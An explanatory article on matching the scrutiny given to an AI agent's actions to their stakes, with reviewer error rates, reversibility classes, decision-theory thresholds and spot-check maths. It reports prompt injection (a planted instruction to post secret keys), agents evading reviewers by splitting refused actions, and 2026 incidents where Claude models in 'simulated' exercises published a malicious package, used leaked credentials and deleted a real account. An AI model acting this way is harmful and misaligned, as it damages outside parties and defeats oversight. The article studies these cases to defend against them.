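# Scaling oversight and model reasoning to the stakes of an AI agent's action

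## Why some actions of an AI agent get more checking than others

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions through software tools, such as running a command on a computer, changing a file, sending an email or making a payment. One task may take hundreds of actions. Nearly all of them are harmless, but a few could delete a company's records or send its passwords to a stranger. Whoever builds or runs an agent has to decide how closely to check each action before it happens. The developers Anthropic and OpenAI both scale the scrutiny to the stakes, meaning the harm an action could do if it turned out to be wrong. OpenAI (2026) says that when its own staff use Codex, its coding agent, everyday low-risk actions should go ahead without interruption and riskier ones should stop for review.

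### How an agent acts, and where a check fits

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a practical one: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software carries out the actions, in a loop that Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes step by step. The software sends the user's request to the model, which replies with either a final message or a tool call. A tool call is a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The software carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, which can take hundreds of calls.

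When a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "fix the failing tests" (tests are short programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should), the agent will likely run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Searching and reading change nothing. Editing changes files, but Claude Code saves a copy of each one first, so the programmer can undo the edits. Running the tests carries slightly more risk than it appears to, because it executes whatever code the test files contain.

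Suppose the error output points to an outdated table in a database, and the agent adds a seventh step, a command that alters the table. This is routine on a practice copy but could be a disaster on the live database that customers are using. The saved copies wouldn't help, because they cover files and not remote systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists an incident from the company's internal log in which an agent attempted this sort of change on a live production database.

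The natural time to check an action is after the model requests it and before the surrounding software executes it. The software can hold the tool call and pass it to a reviewer, which may be a fixed rule, another model or a person. If the reviewer approves the call, the software runs it. Otherwise, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call and can try another approach. A correct refusal prevents the harm entirely because the call hasn't run yet, whereas a check after execution can only start the process of repairing the damage.

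Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might propose a harmful action. The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it came across. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is private. It may have a goal of its own, which Anthropic tests for but had not seen in practice when it wrote its account. Or an outsider may have diverted it by prompt injection, an instruction planted in a page, file or message that the agent reads.

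Prompt injection is possible because the agent's loop puts the output of every tool call into the same conversation as the user's request. Text in a downloaded file therefore reaches the model through much the same channel as text from the user. For example, a file in the programmer's project might contain an instruction to post the project's secret keys to a certain web address "for validation". If the model treats this instruction as legitimate, it will request a tool call to post the keys while it is fixing some tests.

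### What extra scrutiny costs

An action that deserves more care can get more reasoning from the agent, a stronger automated reviewer, or more human involvement. These three measures use different resources.

Current models can write text to themselves before they answer or act, and the reasoning budget is how much of it they may write. Developers measure it in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models describes effort settings from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them, and puts the resulting reasoning at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Customers pay the output rate for these tokens. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page quotes for that model, 500 tokens of reasoning before a tool call cost two cents and 20,000 tokens cost 80 cents. Over a task of 200 calls,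 the totals are $4 and $160. More reasoning also takes longer, because a model writes its tokens one after another.

According to Anthropic's *Effort* documentation, several recent models let developers change the effort setting mid-conversation, so an agent could read files at low effort and switch to a higher setting before changing a database. For Fable 5.2, though, the same documentation describes the gains above "high" as uneven and says that "max" often improves only slightly on the level below it. Models also think longer about harder problems at any given setting, but a high-stakes action can be easy, such as deleting a database with one short command.

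An automated reviewer can be as simple as a rule that lets any read-only command through, which costs next to nothing. A model reviewer has to read at least part of the conversation before it can judge a call. At Fable 5.2's prices, reading 20,000 tokens costs 16 cents if they are new to the provider's system, and less than half a cent if the system has kept them from an earlier call. The reviewer's output costs extra and can range from a single word to several pages of reasoning. A developer can strengthen the reviewer by letting it reason or by choosing a more capable model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated reviewers for Codex and found that more powerful models were better at spotting risk and at working out what the user had intended.

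The main drawbacks of having a person approve an agent's actions are the attention it takes and the delay it causes, more than the money. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer from which the agent cannot reach the network or change other files. The other 720 needed to go outside it, and under manual approval each would have stopped the work until somebody answered. If each answer takes 30 seconds, answering them all would take six hours of uninterrupted work. The real delay is probably longer, because the agent also has to wait while people are in meetings or asleep. When an automated reviewer took the person's place, the work stopped for the user three times over the same 10,000 actions.

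### Asking about everything, and asking about nothing

The simplest policies treat all actions alike. One is to ask a person to approve every action. This leads to approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions become less attentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that they have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day while trying to get something else done. Most of those approvals are surely correct, since most of the commands are safe, but this makes it easy to approve the rare unsafe command without noticing.

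People also find ways to avoid the approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switch to a mode with no enforced limits, and a sizeable minority at OpenAI who had told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so that one rule permits nearly anything. A policy of asking about everything therefore tends to turn into one of asking about almost nothing, without anybody having decided that it should.

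An agent that never asks for approval works well almost all the time, but in April 2026 a coding agent on a routine task deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with every backup. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The company was lucky that its cloud provider restored the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Even someone watching closely can't count on interrupting an action that takes nine seconds. Software firms aren't the only ones at risk. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* describes a case in which the reported loss forced the broadcaster to postpone the premiere.

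The more actions agents take, the more often rare events happen. If, for illustration, one action in 100,000 is ruinous, a programmer whose agent takes 200 actions a day would see one every 500 days on average, and in the meantime could reasonably feel that the approval prompts were a waste of time. A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would see one every ten days.

### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

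A reviewer can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through (statisticians call this the false-negative rate). The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it stops or passes up for further review. Anthropic measured both for the automated reviewer in Claude Code, using 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to overstep. The published percentages correspond to roughly these counts, if one treats all the ordinary calls as harmless:

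| | Stopped | Let through | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 43 | 9 | 52 | miss rate: 9/52 = 17% |
| Harmless actions | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 | false-alarm rate: 40/10,000 = 0.4% |

The miss rate rests on few cases. With 9 misses in 52, a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

Neither rate means much alone. A reviewer that stopped everything would have a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and one that let everything through would have the reverse. The share of stops that are false alarms depends on how common dangerous actions are, which the table cannot show because Anthropic collected its two rows separately. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the reviewer in the table would stop about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five of every six stops would be false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would stop about 500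 harmless actions to catch the same 8 dangerous ones, which would bring back approval fatigue if a person had to review the stops.

### The case for scaling scrutiny to stakes

Imagine that a person has one hour to spend on 1,000 proposed actions. Spread evenly, the hour allows 3.6 seconds for each, hardly enough to read the command. Spent on the ten most dangerous, it allows six minutes for each, enough to look up what a command would actually do and to ask the agent's user about it. The same arithmetic applies to a budget of reasoning tokens or reviewer calls. The conclusion it suggests is that, for a given cost, scrutiny scaled to stakes prevents more harm than uniform scrutiny. To get there, one needs four premises:

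1. Harm is concentrated in few actions.
2. A cheap check can recognise those actions before they run.
3. More scrutiny improves the decision on them.
4. The scheme still works once the agents, attackers and reviewers it involves respond to it.

One argument for checking some actions more than others is that a few actions carry most of the expected harm, which is the probability that an action goes wrong multiplied by the damage if it does. Figures like the one from Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls, of which 0.8% appeared irreversible, make this plausible at first. But harm may instead build up over many steps, each unremarkable, in which case there may be no single action that justifies several minutes of review.

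The step that recognises dangerous actions has to use little time and compute because it must look at every action, including the vast majority that turn out to be fine. If it examined each one at length, every action would again get the same heavy scrutiny. It also has to happen before the action runs, often on thin evidence. In the coding job above, the command that alters the table may be identical whether the database is a practice copy or the live one. If this step mistakes a dangerous action for a routine one, the action gets no more scrutiny than reading a file, however good the later reviewers are.

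Extra checking helps only if those reviewers decide better than the simpler check would have, and spending more time or computation doesn't guarantee that. If nothing in the conversation reveals whether the database is live, a model may reason about the question for 20,000 tokens and still be guessing. A person given six minutes can find out, but only if they use the time to check.

Finally, the people and models under the scheme change their behavior while it operates. An agent whose action is refused may reach the same result through several smaller steps, none of which looks dangerous. An attacker who learns which actions get only a light check will aim for those. A human reviewer who has approved a hundred flagged actions in a row may barely read the next. Developers already plan for some of this. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer, and their system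 halts a run after repeated refusals.

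## What makes an action high-stakes

To tell whether harm is concentrated in a few actions, we need a way to estimate how much harm each action could do. The stakes of an action are the harm it would cause if it were the wrong choice, compared with the outcome of the correct choice. They depend on how badly the action affects each person, record or system it touches (severity), how many it touches (reach), how much of the damage someone can undo and how difficult that is (reversibility), and how long the harm continues before anyone notices (delay).

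For harm that builds up at a steady rate, a simple formula combines all four:

*H = n × (s × (d + r) + p)*

The harm from an agent's mistake can be estimated as *n* × (*s* × (*d* + *r*) + *p*), where *n* is the number of people affected, *s* is what each person loses per hour, *d* is the hours before anyone notices, *r* is the hours the repair takes, and *p* is what each person loses permanently. Suppose a mistake locks 500 customers out of a service, which costs each of them $2 an hour plus $10 in unrecoverable records. If someone notices after three hours and the repair takes one, the harm is 500 × ($2 × 4 + $10) = $9,000. If nobody notices for 48 hours, the same mistake costs $54,000. Few real harms are this easy to calculate, and some, such as a leaked medical record, have no agreed price.

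### What it takes to undo an action

Reversibility is the hardest of the four to judge, because an "undo" command may restore less than it seems to. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Reading from a database |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
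| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, which leaves a small trace when deleted |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending confidential text to an outsider |

An action belongs in R1 only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, whoever the agent acts for can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion was hard to recover at best, because the cloud provider had to restore the data.

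Delay lets harm build up and makes an action harder to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a second writer edit it afterwards, then restored the copy saved at the start. This erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. Merging the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged, which protected the second writer's work but did not undo the agent's mistake.

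People who know the definitions well can still disagree about how to apply them. When one of the two authors reviewed draft labels for 148 tools with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the draft for 75 tools and were higher for 67. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it.

### Difficulty, doubt, suspicion and permission

People often confuse stakes with how difficult an action is, how unsure the agent is about it, how suspicious it looks, or whether the user permitted it. Each of these can be high when the stakes are low, and low when the stakes are high:

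| | High, with low stakes | Low, with high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Tracing an obscure bug through thousands of lines of code | Deleting a live database with one short command |
| The agent's doubt | Guessing which of two files holds a setting, then opening one to see | Paying a large invoice into an account that the agent wrongly takes to be the supplier's |
| Suspicious appearance | Sending made-up passwords to a test server | Entering a patient's dose as 50 mg when it should be 5 mg |
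| Lack of permission | Renaming a scratch file that nobody asked the agent to touch | Erasing a customer database because the user explicitly ordered it |

An agent that reasoned more about difficult actions would think hard about the obscure bug and barely at all about the deletion. Doubt is a better guide to the stakes because it bears on how likely the action is to be wrong, but it doesn't indicate how much damage would follow. An agent can also be confidently mistaken, as with the invoice. Suspicion is useful against attackers and misbehaving agents, but much less so against an honest mistake in a form.

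Permission makes an action less likely to be wrong, since the user probably wants what they asked for, but it doesn't reduce the damage if the user was mistaken. The automated reviewer that OpenAI uses for Codex assesses risk and authorisation separately, so it can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

### A harm scale and a grid

When Anthropic compared coding sessions under human and automated review, it had a model grade the harm in each session from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a live production database is a 7, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A separate scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which kept permission distinct from stakes.

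A single score makes sessions easy to compare, but it combines severity, reach and reversibility. Two actions that both score 7 might need quite different safeguards, since a backup can restore deleted rows but does nothing about a leaked password. The three published reference points don't mention delay. They also measure harm to a company, so it's unclear how to score an agent that endangered the public. Adding scores together isn't meaningful either, so it's unclear how to grade a thousand actions that would each score 1.

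Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, keep two of the ingredients apart. In their design for approval systems, developers classify each action by whether anyone can undo it and by how much damage it would do if wrong. They name the two questions without sorting particular actions, so the examples in this grid are illustrative:

| | Low impact | High impact |
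|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Editing a file that has a saved copy | Switching off an online shop's checkout |
| Hard to undo | Sending a colleague an email with a typo | Deleting a live database and its backups |

The grid is better than the scale at showing what kind of protection an action needs. A shop can tolerate an agent switching off its checkout by mistake if someone is watching and can switch it back on, but the deletion needs a check beforehand. However, the grid leaves out delay, which is the difference between losing the checkout for ten minutes and losing it for a weekend. It also treats reach as part of impact. Huang and Zhou warn that categories that are too coarse block safe actions, while ones that are too fine become a burden to maintain.

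### Four hard cases

An action's stakes depend on its circumstances, so a list of dangerous commands can only approximate them. For example, a programmer's agent "pushes" code when it uploads it to a repository, a shared store for a project's files. A mistaken push to a team's private repository is usually easy to reverse, but strangers may copy code from a public one within minutes, and deleting the code won't retrieve those copies. Because the command can be nearly identical in both cases, Anthropic has its reviewer look up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. The contents matter too, since publishing code that is already public discloses nothing.

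In a case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, stored on the user's own machine or on a server shared by the whole team. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local ones. The command destroys the same branches whichever the user meant, so the wording of the request affects how likely the deletion is to be a mistake but not how much damage it could do. Anthropic's reviewer is meant to block the command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Judging consent seems to be the harder part of its job. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action.

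Suppose a customer service agent pays 1,000 refunds of $20 each. If it makes unrelated mistakes in 1% of cases, the expected loss is ten refunds, or $200. If it has misread the refund policy, every payment is wrong and the loss is $20,000. In either case, the agent's reading of the policy or the running total deserves more scrutiny than any single refund. For compensable actions, Waghmare and Sufi suggest that the agent either ask each time or work within a budget set in advance. With a budget of $500, the agent would have to stop and ask after 25 refunds.

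An agent can also do harm by failing to act. If an agent that watches a mailbox fails to pass on an urgent message, it makes no tool call, so checks on tool calls won't catch the failure. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, the group of calls for monitoring email and alerting operators to urgent messages had an average risk score of 1.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. That seems fair for an unnecessary alert, but a missed alert could do far more harm. The definition of stakes includes that harm because it compares what the agent did with what it should have done. Checks on tool calls can even cause this kind of harm, for instance by blocking an urgent security fix.

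### When Claude attacked real systems in "simulated" tests

In all four of these cases, the relevant facts were at least available to someone who looked. In 2026, Anthropic found that several Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems while working on what they had been told was an exercise. The exercises were capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, and no prompt specified which systems were in scope. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released versions have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account in July. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident and withdrew some of the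 earlier conclusions.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to attack a fictional company, and it read that somebody there regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. It published a malicious package under that name so that the target would install it. The model was connected to the real PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. The same action would have hurt nobody in a sealed simulation. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into that firm's live database.

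The same commands would have been harmless in a simulation but were an attack on the real internet. Mythos 5 came close to noticing that the target was real. At action 81 of 1,881, it remarked that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups resembled those of the real internet. In the next step it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be unacceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It never tested this systematically. When Anthropic replayed the run to action 81 and asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model put the chance at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to at most 1 or 2%. Even a 5% chance of attacking strangers' computers would have been a good reason to stop and check.

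The outputs of the model's tool calls contained evidence that it was acting on real systems. Anthropic showed these outputs to other instances of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the rest of the run, and they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly said that a system was real in three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

A mistaken belief may not fully explain the incidents, though. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' own conduct. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed, and it attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. One reason was an experiment that replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this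 possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

One line of text was enough in the replays, which makes the real outcome more frustrating. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which a developer can always roll back by cutting its conversation short, from its changes to the world, which may be permanent. Correcting Mythos 5 before it published the package would have taken almost no effort, but afterwards no correction to the model could have removed the package from the machines that had installed it.

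Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After about 1,800 actions against its intended target, it found a real company with nearly the same name. It recognised that the website and its users were real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, downloaded user data and deleted an account. Anthropic replayed this run too, and the model acted against the site in 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years reduced this only to 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was only reading. A prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had understood the stakes reasonably well but wrongly believed it had permission, so a warning about the stakes alone would probably not have stopped it.

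The third model, an internal research model, did investigate whether the internet was real, and after roughly 50,000 tokens decided that it was a sealed replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system, which it took for another competitor's target, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. That was probably lucky, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked 7% of this model's actions, compared with 66% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 4.7, possibly because the run looked so much like a normal exercise despite the high stakes.

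An automated reviewer can also repeat the agent's mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews runs afterward, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about half when those claims were removed.

The incident that Anthropic added in September happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, which was the safe action, but the command for doing so didn't work because of a second configuration error. It tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile it broke into an outside party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. Anthropic didn't identify the break-in until August. According to Anthropic's July account, the two organisations it had managed to contact about the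 earlier incidents hadn't noticed anything either. It is therefore realistic to assume a long delay before anyone discovers the harm.

### Is the harm in single actions or in sequences?

Anthropic found that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, but we can't settle the question with this figure because Anthropic assessed each call in isolation and couldn't reliably link calls into sessions.

The timelines of the 2026 incidents give some evidence of how concentrated harmful actions are, though only for three unusual runs. In the Mythos 5 run, publishing the first package and exploiting the stolen login details took up about 160 of 1,881 actions, or 9%. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the attack on the real company took up about 7% of the actions. For the research model, the stretches in which it was breaking into or working through outside systems made up about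 30%. These shares overstate the number of actions that did damage, because they also include a lot of reading and failed attempts. Harm was therefore concentrated in all three runs, but it involved more than a single step.

Most of the Mythos 5 run was preparation, such as looking for a phone number and for an email provider that PyPI would accept. At action 81, the model defended this by arguing that registering a throwaway account was not itself the harmful act, which is true of that step alone. But the plan still required publishing the package, and a reviewer who stopped that step would have prevented the damage. Long sequences like this are compatible with the first premise as long as the reviewer knows enough of the history to recognise the decisive step.

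Waghmare and Sufi's results suggest how much an agent's history can matter. They examined 29 recorded runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action involved. A rule that requires approval for any action that changes something would have stopped 18 of these actions. If the rule also required approval for any action that could send data out of the system after the agent had read some, it would have stopped all 29, with nine extra approval requests over 1,209 ordinary runs. Stopping the additional 11 depends on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, because an agent can hide data in the address it requests. That assumption worked well in the test, but the runs came from one older model, and Waghmare and Sufi chose how to classify the tools.

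The refunds are a more serious problem for the premise, because none of the thousand payments is decisive. The same problem arises when an agent makes a dataset slightly less accurate with every edit, or when somebody deliberately splits a harm into small steps. Scrutiny then has to apply to something larger than a single action, such as a running total or a plan. *POLAR* (2026) does this by calculating a cumulative loss for a whole sequence of tool calls. The premise is therefore strongest for disclosures, deletions and large payments, where the damage happens at an identifiable moment, and weakest for harm that accumulates.

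## How much scrutiny an action is worth: the decision theory

Once someone has estimated the harm an action could do, they can compare it with the time and resources a check would take. Suppose an action is harmful with probability *p*, and the harm would be *H*. A reviewer catches a share *r* of harmful actions and wrongly stops a share *f* of harmless ones. Each wrongful stop causes a loss *B*, mostly of time, and each review uses resources worth *c* whatever the verdict. Only *H* has the same meaning here as in the harm formula above.

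### When a review pays for itself

Without a review, the expected loss on each action is *pH*. With one, the reviewer still misses some harmful actions, which costs *p*(1 − *r*)*H* on average. The review itself adds *c*, and wrongful stops add (1 − *p*)*fB*. Comparing the two totals, a review pays when

*p·r·H > c + (1 − p)·f·B*

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, a review costs one cent, and a wrongful stop costs $5 of a programmer's time. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 89% of harmful actions and stops 0.4% of harmless ones, which are the rates Anthropic has reported, from separate tests, for the reviewer in Claude Code. The right-hand side comes to three cents, two of them for false alarms, so a review is worthwhile if the harm would exceed about $34. If a wrongful stop cost $50, the threshold would be about $240.

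The formula assumes that a caught action does no harm and that a company can always buy more review at the same price. If the company has only one hour of a reviewer's time and can't buy more, *c* should also include the harm the reviewer could have prevented by checking something else.

### Paying for a stronger reviewer

A company that already has an automated reviewer should judge a better one by what it adds. If 1 marks the existing reviewer and 2 the stronger one, the upgrade pays when

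*p·(r₂ − r₁)·H > (c₂ − c₁) + (1 − p)·(f₂ − f₁)·B*

Suppose a human check costs $2 more per action than an alternative check, catches 97% of harmful actions instead of 89%, and produces just as many false alarms. The human check is worth the extra money only if the harm would exceed $25,000. If the company compared it with no review instead, it would set the threshold at about $2,100 and pay for many human checks that added very little.

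The threshold falls if something has already marked the action as suspicious. The quick first stage of Claude Code's reviewer, for example, misses 6.6% of harmful actions and flags 8.5% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of a million actions are harmful, a filter with those rates flags 934 of them, along with 84,915 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged action is harmful is then 934 in 85,849, or about 1.1%, and the $2 human check is worth its cost if the action could do more than about $2,300 of damage. For an action that the filter passes, the probability drops to 0.007% and the threshold rises to about $350,000, so an action that could do $1 million of damage would still deserve a human check.

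This calculation assumes independence, meaning that the harmful actions the filter flags are no easier or harder for later reviewers to catch than those it misses. That is probably false, because the filter is likely to flag the more obvious cases, which the automated reviewer would also catch without help. If the automated reviewer caught 95% of the flagged harmful actions and a person caught 98%, the person would add three percentage points instead of eight, and the threshold would be about $6,100. Independence can also fail for the harmful actions the filter misses, since whatever misled the filter may mislead later reviewers too.

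### What information and thinking are worth

The inequality is a special case of what decision theory calls the value of information, which is how much better off someone expects to be if they learn something before deciding. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints the 1966 paper in which Howard worked out an example. A company is bidding for a contract. Its own costs could be anything from zero to $96,000, and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to $192,000, with every value equally likely. (These are Howard's figures multiplied by $96,000.) The best bid is $120,000, for an expected profit of $27,000. Learning its own costs first would add only $1,000 to the expected profit, whereas learning the rival bid would add $27,000, because the company could then decide whether to win the contract and at what price. Learning both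 would add $29,000, more than the two gains combined.

Howard used the value of a clairvoyant's error-free answers as an upper limit on what any real investigation could be worth. Here, the limit is the value of a perfect reviewer, which is *pH*, the probability of harm times its size. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the harm is $1,000, a review is worth at most $1 per action. Two facts can also be worth more together than separately. An agent might go ahead with a deletion if it learned only that the database was live, or only that there was no backup, but stop if it learned both.

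In a follow-up paper, Howard looked at how often the information about costs helps. It makes no difference to the company's profit in 19 of 32 cases, lowers it in seven, and raises it in six. Reviews of agents' actions make a difference even less often, and nearly all of them change nothing. A run of a hundred reviews that change nothing is therefore poor evidence that reviewing is a waste.

Matheson extended the idea to analysis and computation in 1968, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later built it into programs that choose what to compute. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces this history and mentions an early success in the board game Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and continuing optimally, minus a penalty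 for all the computing involved. According to *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), an agent should stop thinking and act once no computation has a positive value.

Suppose an agent is about to run a command that alters a database, and it estimates a 2% chance that the database is live and not a practice copy. Altering a live database would cost $10,000, and leaving a practice copy unaltered would cost $50. The expected loss is $200 for running the command and $49 for holding back, so the agent should hold back. Looking up the database's address would settle the question and save nearly all of that $49. More reasoning would save nothing if the conversation contains no further evidence. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists two cases in which computation is pointless: when it can't make a difference, as with that reasoning,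 and when it takes too long.

Current models don't seem to ration their thinking this way by themselves. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. In one version, each question carried a visible score between 1 and 15, assigned at random. The correlation between a question's score and the tokens spent on it was 0.00 in the shortest exams and 0.11 in the longest. Position mattered much more. With scores held equal, the correlation between effort and position in the 20-question exams was −0.48, meaning that later questions tended to get less effort. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but still didn't direct it to the questions with higher scores.

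These were mostly small open-weight models answering exam questions, so stronger agents handling dangerous commands may do better. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that three frontier models improved on four benchmarks when choosing what to compute was an explicit step. They improved in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, but the benefit was better task results, not less harm. Until somebody shows that agents respond to stakes, it's safer to have the surrounding software set the reasoning budget for a high-stakes action than to rely on telling the agent that the action matters.

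### Letting a reviewer decline to decide

A reviewer can approve an action, stop it, or decline to decide. Engineers call declining the "reject option", and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a classifier that has it. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of diagnosing a tumour, where a mistake is serious enough that an uncertain program should leave the case to an expert.

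Suppose an automated reviewer estimates that an action is harmful with probability *q*. If approving a harmful action costs *H* and stopping a harmless one costs *B*, the expected cost is *qH* for approving and (1 − *q*)*B* for stopping. If a person would always decide correctly and charges $2, the reviewer should escalate whenever both expected costs exceed $2. With *H* at $10,000 and *B* at $5, it should escalate when *q* is between 0.02% and 60%. Above 60%, the reviewer should stop the action without escalating, since stopping is probably right and a mistake costs only $5. If *H* were $100, escalation would start at 2%.

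Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small model to make this three-way choice for agents' actions: execute, ask or refuse. Whoever deploys it can move the boundary between executing and asking with a single threshold, so a hospital's record system can ask more often than a personal notes app. Chen, Hu and Wang trace the design partly to learning to defer, which means training a model to hand over cases that somebody else would decide better. Deferral improves on Chow's approach when the person makes mistakes too. For example, a reviewer may be very unsure about an action that a tired programmer would understand even less, in which case escalating it wastes $2.

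### Spot checks and the square root of risk

So far, each action has come up for review once, but a company doing spot checks may pick agents or accounts to inspect day after day without tracking which ones it has cleared. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, proved that in this setting, inspecting each in proportion to its risk finds the culprit no faster than picking uniformly at random.

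Press was writing about airport and police screening. One of *N* people is the culprit, and the screeners know the probability *pᵢ* that it is person *i*. Each check picks person *i* with probability *qᵢ*, regardless of earlier checks. If *i* is the culprit, finding them takes 1/*qᵢ* checks on average, so the overall average is the sum of *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*. Picking uniformly at random makes every *qᵢ* equal to 1/*N*, so the average is *N* checks. Picking in proportion to risk makes every term in the sum equal to 1, so the average is also *N*. It does no better because the screeners waste time rechecking the same innocent people who look risky.

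The sum is smallest when *qᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*. Scientific American's *Face Value* explains that somebody nine times as likely as the average traveller to be the culprit should face three times as many checks. Suppose a company has 100 accounts, ten of which are each nine times as risky as any of the others. Finding the culprit takes an average of 100 checks with random picking, 100 with proportional picking and 80 with the square-root rule. If the company kept a list and worked through it once from the riskiest account down, it would need an average of only 30.5.

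That last figure is a good reason to keep a list. The square-root rule is for cases where keeping one is impossible or where one look may not be enough. Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling* extends the derivation to imperfect checks. If a check identifies culprit *i* only with probability *sᵢ*, the best *qᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*/*sᵢ*, so people whose wrongdoing is harder to spot should face more checks.

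This result applies to random audits of agents that run for months, but not directly to reviewing tool calls before they run, because each call comes up once and there is no single culprit to find. If an undetected bad agent does *hᵢ* of damage per day, the same algebra makes audit frequency proportional to the square root of *pᵢhᵢ*, so an agent with 100 times the expected daily harm should get ten times the audits. The proof also assumes the culprit's behaviour is fixed, but a strategic opponent would adapt.

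### When the inputs are wrong

The thresholds above look precise, but every number in them is an estimate.

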